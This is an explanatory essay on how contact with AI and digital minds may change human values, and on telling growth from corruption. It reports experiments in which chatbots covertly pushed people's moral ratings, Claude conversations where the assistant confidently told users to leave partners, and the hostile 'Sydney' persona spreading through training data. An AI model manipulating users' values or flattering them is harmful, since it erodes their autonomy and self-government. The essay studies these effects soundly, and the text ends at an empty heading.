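# A People's Right to Shape Its Own Values After Contact with Digital Minds

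## Why living beside digital minds raises a question about human values

One forecast holds that if humans come to live among minds that run on computers, and deal with them daily, human ideas of what is good and right will shift. Some of that shift might be moral progress. Some of it might be damage that nobody notices, because the people who would have noticed have changed too. This possibility raises two questions in moral and political philosophy, which are how to tell progress from damage and whether a people as a group, distinct from its individual members, may claim a right to direct the change.

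### Digital minds and contact

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a simulation of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves.

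Whether any digital mind exists today depends on what a mind needs. The usual candidate is consciousness, and experts disagree widely about whether AI has it. According to *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026), some prominent scientists hold that existing AI is already conscious, others that only future machines could be, and others that no machine ever will be. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined a range of leading theories in one probabilistic model and concluded that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. Such results settle little, partly because they depend on how much weight each theory gets. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calculates that, under one optimistic reading of the evidence, changing only these weights lowers the probability that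 current language models are conscious from 0.793 to 0.099.

Two surveys give similar long-run forecasts. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 specialists when computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist, and the median answers were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. But in a separate survey of AI researchers, reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the median estimates were 1% for such systems existing in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The questions differed slightly, so the match at 2100 is only rough.

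Much of the question about values does not depend on whether digital minds are conscious, because people can love, obey or imitate a system that has no experiences. However, at least on accounts of moral status that require consciousness, a people that comes to care about the welfare of digital minds has recognised something true only if those minds are conscious. Otherwise, its concern is misplaced.

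Contact here means regular dealings between a human community and digital minds as advisers, companions, workers or neighbours. Anthropologists have an older term, acculturation, for what follows when human groups meet. Redfield, Linton and Herskovits (1936), in *The Study of Acculturation*, defined it as the changes that result when groups with different cultures come into "direct and continuous contact". They sorted cases by whether a people adopted the newcomers' ways voluntarily or by force, whether one side dominated the other, and how the groups compared in size.

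Those distinctions also apply to digital minds, but two things would be new. First, their population could grow much faster. Because computers copy software quickly and exactly, Shulman and Bostrom argue, population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. Second, someone would manufacture the newcomers. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed expected companies to make most of the early digital minds, chiefly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China. For a town anywhere else, contact might resemble the arrival of missionaries or traders whose senders had decided beforehand what they would bring. Contact might also come mostly through work, since the median respondent expected only about a tenth of digital minds to be designed for social interaction, though around a third of respondents expected a majority to be.

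### Values and the path they take

Values are what people hold to be good, right or worth caring about. The psychologist Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He classes them as beliefs tied to emotion. The belief that people ought to sit up with the sick is a value, unlike the belief that a fever has broken, which concerns a fact. In samples from 67 nations, Schwartz found the same pattern of conflict and compatibility among ten broad kinds of value, including benevolence, tradition, security and self-direction, although people ranked the ten very differently. Much value change will therefore be a change in how people rank their values.

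Facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because a new fact can change what someone wants without changing the underlying value. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes a person who likes chocolates and believes that a yellow box holds some. On learning that the box is empty, the person loses interest in it but likes chocolates as much as before. Ammann contrasts this with genuine value change, and divides such change into replacement, development and refinement. In the examples given, Anna gives up meat after changing her view of the moral standing of animals. Bob keeps his value of courage and adds compassion. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out deceiving people in other ways.

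A value trajectory is the path a person's or a people's values take over time. In Ammann's account, these paths fork. A child who finds all violence atrocious may grow into a pacifist, or into someone who thinks the state must keep a monopoly on force to reduce violence overall. The child's experiences and the ideas they encounter determine which view they reach, because the early feeling alone does not.

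Some philosophers would object that the deepest values never change, and that what looks like change is only better information about how to serve them, as with the yellow box. If they were right, digital minds could teach or mislead people about facts, but would raise no further question about values. Ammann's best reply is that people keep facing situations they have never considered. If values were fixed, every person would already need a latent verdict on all of these situations, including, presumably, on what one owes to a mind that can copy itself, and that is hard to believe.

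### Why values may be fragile

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is a long list of theses about a society that humans share with digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman call the theses very tentative and do not endorse them outright. One is that superintelligent digital minds should exist, thrive and play a major role in shaping the future.

Bostrom and Shulman think that important social values may be vulnerable to forces with no moral aim, such as AI-shaped cultural dynamics, propaganda and indoctrination. One reason they give is that, without regulation, evolutionary dynamics favour whatever reproduces best in the very short run, even against the wishes of existing governments and electorates. Voting is their clearest example. Once a faction can mass-produce minds that reliably support its cause, a society must either regulate the production or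 give up one person, one vote in its present form. Similarly, a moral attitude that AI systems happen to pass on efficiently could displace its rivals without anyone having judged it better.

Bostrom and Shulman also consider individuals. They think that powerful AIs, or humans wielding them, might persuade people easily, and that neurotechnology will eventually allow fairly precise control of human motivation. They acknowledge that people could use such tools to break an addiction or to hold on to an ideal when tempted. But they worry that a person might undergo a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, and that their new motives would leave them with no wish to undo it. Someone who has become perfectly loyal to a faction, for example, does not want to become less loyal.

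Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them. Regret is one of the main ways a society finds its errors, and a choice that leaves no one to regret it removes that warning. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to secure enough opportunity for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on the outcome, with safeguards such as stricter consent and limits on exposure to highly persuasive AI.

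They also warn that advanced AI might enforce constitutions, treaties and laws indefinitely, with exact copies of committed minds upholding minority rights in one place and tyranny in another. Lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change, could therefore come from people defending old values as well as from people spreading new ones. All of this is conjecture from plausible mechanisms. It is a reason to study how contact affects people's values, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

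### Two mistakes, and two senses of corruption

Ammann's series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*, describes two mistakes to avoid. The first is letting AI systems change human values by illegitimate means, and the second is letting them block legitimate change. In her usage, a change is legitimate if it came about by an acceptable process, roughly one that the person could steer or stop, whatever values result. A companion system that uses flattery to draw a lonely man away from his friends would be an example of the first mistake. An example of the second would be an adviser that recommends only what a woman already likes, so that she never encounters the music or argument that would have changed her.

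Protecting people from manipulation by digital minds can easily conflict with letting them learn from those minds. A town that forbids its children to talk with digital minds protects them from manipulation but also keeps them from whatever they might have learned. A town with no rules leaves its children free to learn but risks their being manipulated.

The words "growth" and "corruption" are ambiguous in a similar way. People sometimes judge a change of values by whether the later values are better than the earlier ones, and sometimes by how the change came about. These judgments can conflict. Tricking a bigot out of his bigotry produces a good result through a bad process. A town might also debate a proposal fairly, with everyone listening, and still decide to do something cruel.

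Judging a change in values by its result is difficult because the standard of judgement is one of the things that changed. The later values may be bad by the standards of the earlier ones but good by their own. Later approval can't settle the matter, because if new motives are self-preserving, as Bostrom and Shulman fear, a corrupted person will be just as content as one who has grown. Judging by process avoids this circularity, but it gives no grounds for objecting to the town that reached cruelty by fair debate.

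### A town that stopped nursing its dying

In an invented town, families have always nursed their dying at home. Then digital minds move to the town and do the nursing better. Thirty years later, most people think the old duty was wrong. The dying suffer less, and nearly everyone approves of the change.

The townspeople now believe that digital minds nurse better, and in the example this is true. They also believe that the old duty was wrong, but that is a value judgment, and it doesn't follow from the fact about nursing. Before the digital minds arrived, a family nursing a grandmother had no better nurse to call, so one could say that the duty has lapsed without saying that it was ever a mistake.

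A defender of the change would first argue that the dying suffer less. That is an improvement by a standard the town already held, since much of the point of the nursing was to ease death. On this view the town resembles Clara with her honesty, because it still cares about the dying and now better understands what caring for them requires. The defender might justify calling the old duty wrong by saying that people often see the harm a custom did only after they have an alternative, and that a custom has to be justified to the person in pain.

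A critic would ask how much weight the approval deserves. Schwartz reports that people typically give more importance to values they can readily act on and less to those they cannot, except that material well-being and security become more important when out of reach. A town with no need for home nursing would probably think less of the duty whether or not it was a good one. Schwartz also describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. If so, much of the approval after thirty years comes from adults who grew up without ever nursing anyone, not from people who once held the duty and reconsidered it. The critic might add that nursing taught families things that a measure of suffering leaves out, such as familiarity with death, and that soon nobody will be able to compare the two ways of life from experience.

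The example doesn't describe how the thirty years went. The digital minds may have gently praised each family that handed over the work, or they may have offered to teach the families their methods. The town may have argued about it every winter, or never. Someone who judges by process needs these details to begin, though someone who judges by result may think they don't matter.

### Why the question goes to a people as well as to each person

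Taken separately, there may be nothing wrong with any household's choice. Each family found a better nurse for one dying relative, and let us suppose that nobody lied to them and any of them could have refused. But no one chose the combined result, which is a town where the duty has gone and children learn that it was wrong.

This is partly because some values belong to groups. *Values* (2015), a review of the psychological research, notes that societies and cultures have their own norms and priorities about what people ought to do. The duty to nurse at home was one of these. It relied on neighbours who would sit through a night and employers who would forgive a week's absence. A family that wants to keep it up after everyone else has stopped will find it far harder, so each household's freedom to say no does not keep the custom available.

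A group's values can also change even if no member's values do. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, in which a society may acquire values, abandon them, or have particular values redistributed among its members. Births and deaths alone can cause this redistribution. In that case, checking each person for signs of manipulation will reveal none, whatever caused the change.

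So the question is also for the people, meaning a group that shares institutions and a culture and lasts across generations. Individualists will answer that if every household was free and well informed, nobody was wronged. They will add that leaving the decision to the "town" in practice means some townspeople deciding for others, including for the daughter who wants the better nurse for her mother tonight. Those who think a people can have a claim of its own must say what the group lost that no individual lost, and who may speak for the group in asking for it back. They must also say whether digital minds that have lived in the town for thirty years belong to the group, and how large it is, since philosophers dispute whether humanity as a whole counts as a people.

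## How contact with AI changes what people value

Contact with AI can change values through conversation, when a system argues for a view or answers someone who asks what is right. It can also change them without conversation, by affecting which stories and ideas reach people, how quickly new ones replace old ones, and which duties are still useful. The evidence is strongest for conversations, because researchers can run experiments on them, but it covers weeks at most. Support for the wider changes is mostly argument, along with one well-documented case from the board game Go. The systems in these studies are language models and game-playing programs, which may not be digital minds, but people already take advice and ideas from them.

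### Persuasion

A persuasive AI system argues for a particular view, adapts its reasons to the listener's replies, and moves the listener somewhat closer to that view. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers because they cost the donor money, but they don't show that the donor's values changed. Someone who gives to a charity after a conversation may have cared about its cause all along and only then learned of the need.

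In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the moral judgement of 53 people, with an average age of 23, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios of mild wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly or a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same act again. Forty-seven gave a third rating about two weeks later.

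For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case under secret instructions to move the participant's rating. It pushed for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. It used questions and comparisons, raising foreseeable harm to make participants stricter or pressure on the wrongdoer to make them more lenient. For the other four, the chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

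When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though this result is based on only 26 people. Ratings of the control scenarios didn't change significantly. The data support an effect that lasted two weeks but not one that grew, because the change between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant for either leniency or strictness. Teng and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as strengthening over that period.

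The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. Teng and colleagues use Cohen's d, which expresses a change relative to the spread of the scores. For the strict condition at follow-up, they give 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results. The test statistic for their main comparison of persuasion with control implies a d of about 0.5 for 51 people, but they report 0.181. Dividing the immediate rise in the strict condition by the spread of the ratings printed beside it gives a little under 1, but they report 1.576. The shifts in scale points, about half a point towards leniency and a point and a quarter towards strictness, are a safer guide.

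A bigger problem with the design is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, since some were extreme by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing high and low control ratings separately, and ratings of the discussed scenarios still moved more straight after the conversation. Over the next two weeks, though, the high control ratings also fell on their own. Thinking about a case for five minutes might also make people more moderate, whoever they talk to. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody discussed the control scenarios. A third group, who discussed each case with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their minds, would have shown whether this happens.

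It is also unclear whether participants' values changed. A participant who comes to think the manager was under pressure from his family may judge the promotion less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. That would be another case like Ammann's yellow box. The punishment ratings changed only weakly and inconsistently, which fits a narrow shift in opinion better than a change in moral outlook.

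Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice where an argument is heading and still like the arguer. But noticing may not help much. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in which people's attitudes shifted even after a warning about the bias.

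### Asking an AI what is right

An adviser may change people without planning to, by answering every question from the same moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two such advisers on the language model GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other as a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall results. They registered their plans for both studies before collecting the data, which left less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

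Researchers measured people's utilitarian and deontological inclinations with 20 moral dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act would bring a better overall result, so the utilitarian outlook accepts the act and the deontological outlook rejects it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject the act. U and D are the strengths of a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations, each between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the person rejects the harm with probability (1 − U) × D when the outlooks conflict, and with probability U + (1 − U) × D when they agree. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives U, and dividing the first by (1 − U) then gives D.

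For example, someone who rejects the harm in 4 of the 10 conflicts and in 9 of the 10 other cases has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. A single question would mix up these two inclinations. Someone who accepts harm in every conflict might care a great deal about consequences or very little about harm, and the other ten dilemmas help distinguish the two.

In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then gave their own verdict, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Among those who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. The scores Lyu and colleagues report have a typical spread of a little under 1. Each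 chatbot raised scores for the inclination it argued from, while scores for the other stayed roughly the same.

These shifts are large, and most of each remained after two weeks. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions about particular cases. The follow-up therefore can't show that they would have judged an unfamiliar case differently.

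The second study comes closer to showing this. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that answered alone, then asked everyone about 11 new public policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for all 11 policies. These included free choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Probably no political party would oppose all of these. Lyu and colleagues argue that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good, and so prefer to leave existing policy alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter still disagree about what the consequences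 will be.

The policy findings are estimates of how much of a chatbot's influence came through the change in inclination. The largest was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the inclinations, so some other factor that affects both inclinations and policy views could have distorted the estimates. Still, the finding matters for self-government because a chatbot that never mentions politics may affect how its users vote, which would give whoever chose its moral principles some influence over those votes.

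Both chatbots in these experiments were deliberately one-sided, and the participants had agreed to spend a long session on moral dilemmas. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do of their own accord. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small model screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, and a larger one graded the risk that each remaining conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

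Severe risks to value judgments appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. For an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day, that would mean at least ten thousand a day. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

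In the conversations with moderate or severe risks to value judgments, users nearly always asked for Claude's judgment. People described a quarrel and asked "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partner toxic or told them to leave. Few users disputed the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than average. Lyu and colleagues exposed their participants to a moral outlook, but many of Claude's users sought a judgment and liked getting one.

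Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment in the December sample. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had changed and who approved of the change. The data also don't link a user's conversations, so someone who asked for one verdict a week for a year would look like 52 people with mild questions.

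### Where the line falls between distorting and teaching

Sharma and colleagues graded these conversations by how much the AI distorted the user's values. They define distortion as a shift in someone's sense of right and wrong "relative to their authentic values". In an example with no distortion, a user repeatedly asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The assistant keeps asking what matters to the user, who eventually reaches a conclusion. In a mild case, a user asks whether it was rude to drop someone without a word after three dates, and the assistant flatly replies that it was. In a moderate case, the assistant tells a student torn between art and engineering, once but with complete confidence, to obey their parents. In a severe case, a user brings questions about divorce, parenting, career, politics and money over several weeks, and says that they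 trust the assistant's judgment above their own.

The rubric therefore depends mainly on who does the judging, how much is at stake and how confidently the assistant speaks, not on whether the advice was good. This is reasonable, since researchers can't know what each user ought to value, but it has odd results. A true and useful rebuke counts against the assistant. Agreement with a judgment the user already holds does not count as distortion, so an assistant that merely endorsed its users' prejudices would be rated as causing none. It could also block the legitimate change that Ammann wants to protect.

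The idea of authentic values is easier to apply to a user whom an AI talks out of a settled view than to one who has not yet formed a view. Ammann's account of how values develop suggests that many people are in the second position when they face a new question, such as what they owe an ageing parent whom a machine could look after. When an assistant helps them form a first opinion, they have no earlier value to compare it with.

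### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument about culture on the idea that culture depends on people who want to continue it. A lullaby, for example, survives because some parent wants to sing it. Borrowing from research on cultural evolution, the paper treats ideas, practices, beliefs and values as "cultural variants", which compete and spread according to how well they get copied. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a recipe or a way of settling quarrels does. Others exploit psychological weaknesses or rely on coercion.

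Until now, every cultural variant has needed people to remember it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think that, as a result, variants that helped a community tended to spread as the community prospered. They also think this dependence limited how much harm a variant could do, even when nobody was thinking about the common good, because a custom that ruined the people who followed it usually disappeared when their community failed.

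Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the check on harmful culture because it is the first technology able to replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. The printing press copied books, but people still wrote, chose and discussed them. AI systems can now compose a song, decide who hears it and talk about it with the listener, and the audience may increasingly be other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt such systems readily, because AI can supply patience and affection that are scarce among humans, and because staying out puts people at a disadvantage once everyone else's conversation runs through AI. Cultural variants that are easy for AI systems to process and pass on would have an advantage whether or not they did people any good, so a harmful ideology could persist after it had exhausted its human followers.

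Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, as they acknowledge, but it lasted partly because machines could reproduce it easily. The same loop between AI output and training data could also reinforce values that are already common, which is one source of the worry about lock-in.

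Kulveit and colleagues call the old check far from perfect. A custom that makes life miserable for women or for a lower caste can last for centuries if the community as a whole survives, and may even help it to compete. One could therefore object that people would lose less by losing the check than claimed. But the argument is mainly about the extremes, and the check may still have made it unlikely that a custom would destroy everyone who practised it.

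Another reply is that people will still choose what they read and whom they talk to, so their preferences will go on shaping culture. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in their milder scenario, where AI systems produce most of culture, but still for people, and human culture flourishes while losing influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People's preferences also protect them imperfectly, since people already choose material that harms them, and an AI system can test thousands of versions to find what they can't resist.

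Kulveit and colleagues' account is weakest on the changes that are hardest to judge. They accept that culture shapes what people want, and they note that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They argue that we can still compare how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This is plausible when a pattern leaves people starving or unable to have children, but the comparison gives much less guidance about the town that stopped nursing its dying, where people disagree about what welfare includes.

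Apart from Sydney and a few trends in AI use, *Gradual Disempowerment* offers reasoning rather than measurements. Ammann co-wrote it, as did two of the four people who wrote *Who's in Charge?*, so the similar concerns in these works do not independently confirm each other. The argument is a good reason to watch how much of culture AI systems make and select, but it does not show how far human influence has already declined.

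### Faster change

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could cause trouble by making culture change faster, even if people remain its only audience and only judges. A company or a political movement could use AI to generate many versions of a message, test them on real audiences and keep whichever spreads best. The same process could produce more compelling conspiracy theories or more absolute moral codes, and displace customs that came to balance competing interests over centuries.

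The speed of change matters because societies learn to resist harmful ideas partly by suffering from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies". In recent decades, people have slowly become more wary of mass spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. If new forms of manipulation arrive faster than a society can learn to recognise them, each may do harm before people develop resistance.

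Faster change also affects who takes part in it. Inglehart argues that people form their values in adolescence and keep them, so a culture changes largely as the young replace the old. This gives the generations decades to argue. If AI companions spread a new attitude through one cohort of teenagers in two years, their parents may barely know about it before it is settled. If AI can also persuade adults, as chatbot experiments suggest it might, the older generation's resistance would be less dependable than before.

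Faster moral debate could have benefits too. Reform has often come painfully late for people suffering under cruel customs, and critics could use the same AI tools to expose a bad argument within hours. But finding out what a custom was for may take a generation of living without it. Faster debate would therefore probably help people correct errors they can see in advance, such as false claims, more than errors that only experience reveals.

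### Values that lose their use

AI can also change values by changing what people need from one another. In the town that stopped nursing its dying, families' sense of duty could have faded along with their unused nursing skills, even if the digital minds never tried to persuade anyone.

People can lose a skill without losing a value. Sharma and colleagues, for example, see no loss of empowerment when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. On their account, the loss matters only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on it. Navigating by the stars probably was not integral in this way for most people. Nursing a dying parent is a less clear case, because people may learn what the dying need by sitting with them.

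A value may begin to weaken before anything replaces it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people invest less in a human ability once they expect machines to take it over. A young person who expects AI to do most translation within ten years has less reason to spend those years learning Finnish, even if human translators are still better today. Fewer people then learn to care about good translation, and later generations may not understand why anyone did.

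Political values may be vulnerable in the same way. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If AI supplied the labour and the tax revenue, governments would lose a practical reason to treat citizens as if they matter. Belief in political equality might survive, but without the need that helped establish it.

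However, people often keep a practice after they stop needing it. Millions run for pleasure, though vehicles now carry messages faster. The practice usually changes in kind, though. Running is now a choice, and people don't think less of a neighbour who doesn't run. If home nursing survived in that form, as a vocation for a few families, the town would no longer treat it as a duty.

### Go after AlphaGo

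The board game Go is the best example so far of contact with AI that looks like growth. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Strong programs soon became available to everyone, and professionals began to study with them and dropped some old teaching. Teachers had long warned pupils against invading a corner early at the 3-3 point, for instance, but the programs did it often and professionals began to do the same.

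Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They rated each move by using a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after it and after the moves the program would have made instead. The smaller the difference, the better the move. They counted a move as novel if it had not appeared in earlier games. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves also became more common and more closely associated with high quality.

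These results are consistent with growth, since players seem to have learned from the machines and explored more instead of only copying them. But the measure of novelty compares each game with past games, so it is a poor guide to how much players at any one time resemble each other. If a hundred professionals all adopt the same surprising opening, they all depart from tradition in the same way.

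Many Go players complain that openings now look alike, and a later study gives the complaint some indirect support. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that quality improved most in the early stages of the game. The improvement came with closer agreement between the players' moves and the AI's suggestions. If most professionals follow similar programs more closely in the opening, their openings will probably become more alike. Go may have gained quality and lost some variety, and whether that counts as growth depends on how much variety matters to its players.

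Go also has winners and losers, while the town's choices do not. Because the program wins, its ratings are good evidence of how strong people's moves are, not just of how closely they match its own. No similar test can settle whether a family was right to nurse its own dying. If an AI system scored moral decisions and people's decisions came to match its scores, the graph might look just like the one for Go, but it would not be evidence of moral progress.

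Even in Go, the improvement is in skill more than in values. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was now an entity that could not be defeated. For him, playing had lost part of its point. A younger professional who grew up with AI programs may never have expected to be better than every other player, human or AI, and may value the game for other reasons. Game records can be used to judge how well both of them play, but not whether Lee lost something that the younger player would have been better off having.

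### The missing decades

The longest follow-up in the experiments on moral judgment lasted about two weeks. A shift still present then might fade within a year, or repeated conversations might deepen it. Participants also took part alone, whereas people normally change their minds around friends, a spouse or a religious community, who may disagree with the new opinion. These people might cancel much of an AI's influence, or spread it if they consult the same system.

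No study has followed a whole culture through contact with AI, and one would be hard to design. Researchers would need to measure a community's values before contact, measure them again over decades, and compare them with those of similar communities that had less contact. Measuring values before contact is already difficult because AI use is so widespread. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million people using ChatGPT every week. Many other things would also change over those decades, and a community that avoided AI for that long would probably differ in other ways. Readers would also judge the results by values that contact with AI had helped to form.

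## Telling growth from corruption in one person

Because a change of values also changes the standard for judging it, a person can judge the same change in opposite ways before and after it happens. A banker who becomes a monk may think it the best thing he ever did, though a year earlier he would have thought it a disaster. Anyone who wants to call such a change growth or corruption must choose between the earlier and later judgments, or find some other basis.

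Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through large personal decisions. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about most. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives tasting durian as an example of the first condition. Becoming a parent is the usual example of a transformative experience. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes how some people who loved parties come to prefer a quiet life after having children, and could not have learned from a parenting book what that would be like.

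Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected value on their best evidence. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't easily do this, because they don't know what parenthood will be like for them, and they don't know whether to judge it by their present preferences or the ones it will give them. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, illustrates this with a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful. In the version that Oxford University Press published, they add that they would never go back. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because becoming a vampire may have caused it.

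Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul as saying that the decision to have a child can sometimes be rational, but that childless people can't make it rationally by imagining the outcomes and scoring them. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit went further in 2006, arguing that big decisions of this kind are not subject to rationality at all. Refusing such an experience doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Rushton points out, someone who decides in their twenties never to risk one will also be a different person by middle age.

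### The person before and the person after

One rule is that a change is growth if the person would have approved of it beforehand. A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this rule. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals intends to give the peasants the large estates he will inherit. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later. If he asks her to in middle age, many readers feel she should refuse, because his younger self foresaw the change and judged it to be corruption.

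But a man who grew up despising his neighbours would also refuse to become someone who eats with them, and the rule would protect his prejudice as firmly as the nobleman's ideals. The rule can also permit too much if each self only has to approve the next small step. An official who overlooks slightly more each year may approve of every step and end up as someone his first self would have reported to the police. Requiring the first self to approve every change avoids this, but then a forty-year-old needs permission from the child he was.

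The opposite rule is that a change is growth if the person approves of it afterwards. This works best for children. A seven-year-old who hates her reading lessons doesn't know what reading will give her, so her gratitude at thirty is a good reason to think her parents were right to insist. However, the vampires are grateful too, and so is anyone whose new motives leave them with no wish to go back, which is the case that worries Bostrom and Shulman. The gratitude of adults who can read is better evidence because people who learn to read can still wish they hadn't. If becoming a vampire removes that ability, the number of vampires who recommend it is not evidence that the change is growth.

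### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) suggests consulting a better-informed version of the person instead of either of these people. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which would comfort him. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want in his actual position, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself.

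Railton's account of a person's good can also serve as a test of value change. A change is growth if the person's better-informed self would want them to have the new values. The test works well when the change depends on a false belief. If a companion system lies to a woman about her brothers and she stops valuing her family, her better-informed self would want her to value it again.

Transformative experiences are a problem for the test. To know vividly what parenthood and childlessness are like, the adviser would have to live both lives, and each life would change the adviser's values. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no single person could take in all the perspectives that full information requires, since what someone can appreciate depends on what they are like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add that nobody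 can reach such an ideal state of mind, so nobody can consult it. The same difficulty affects coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to apply a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A more modest version of the test would correct only the false beliefs behind a change and see whether the new value survives.

### How the person came by the value

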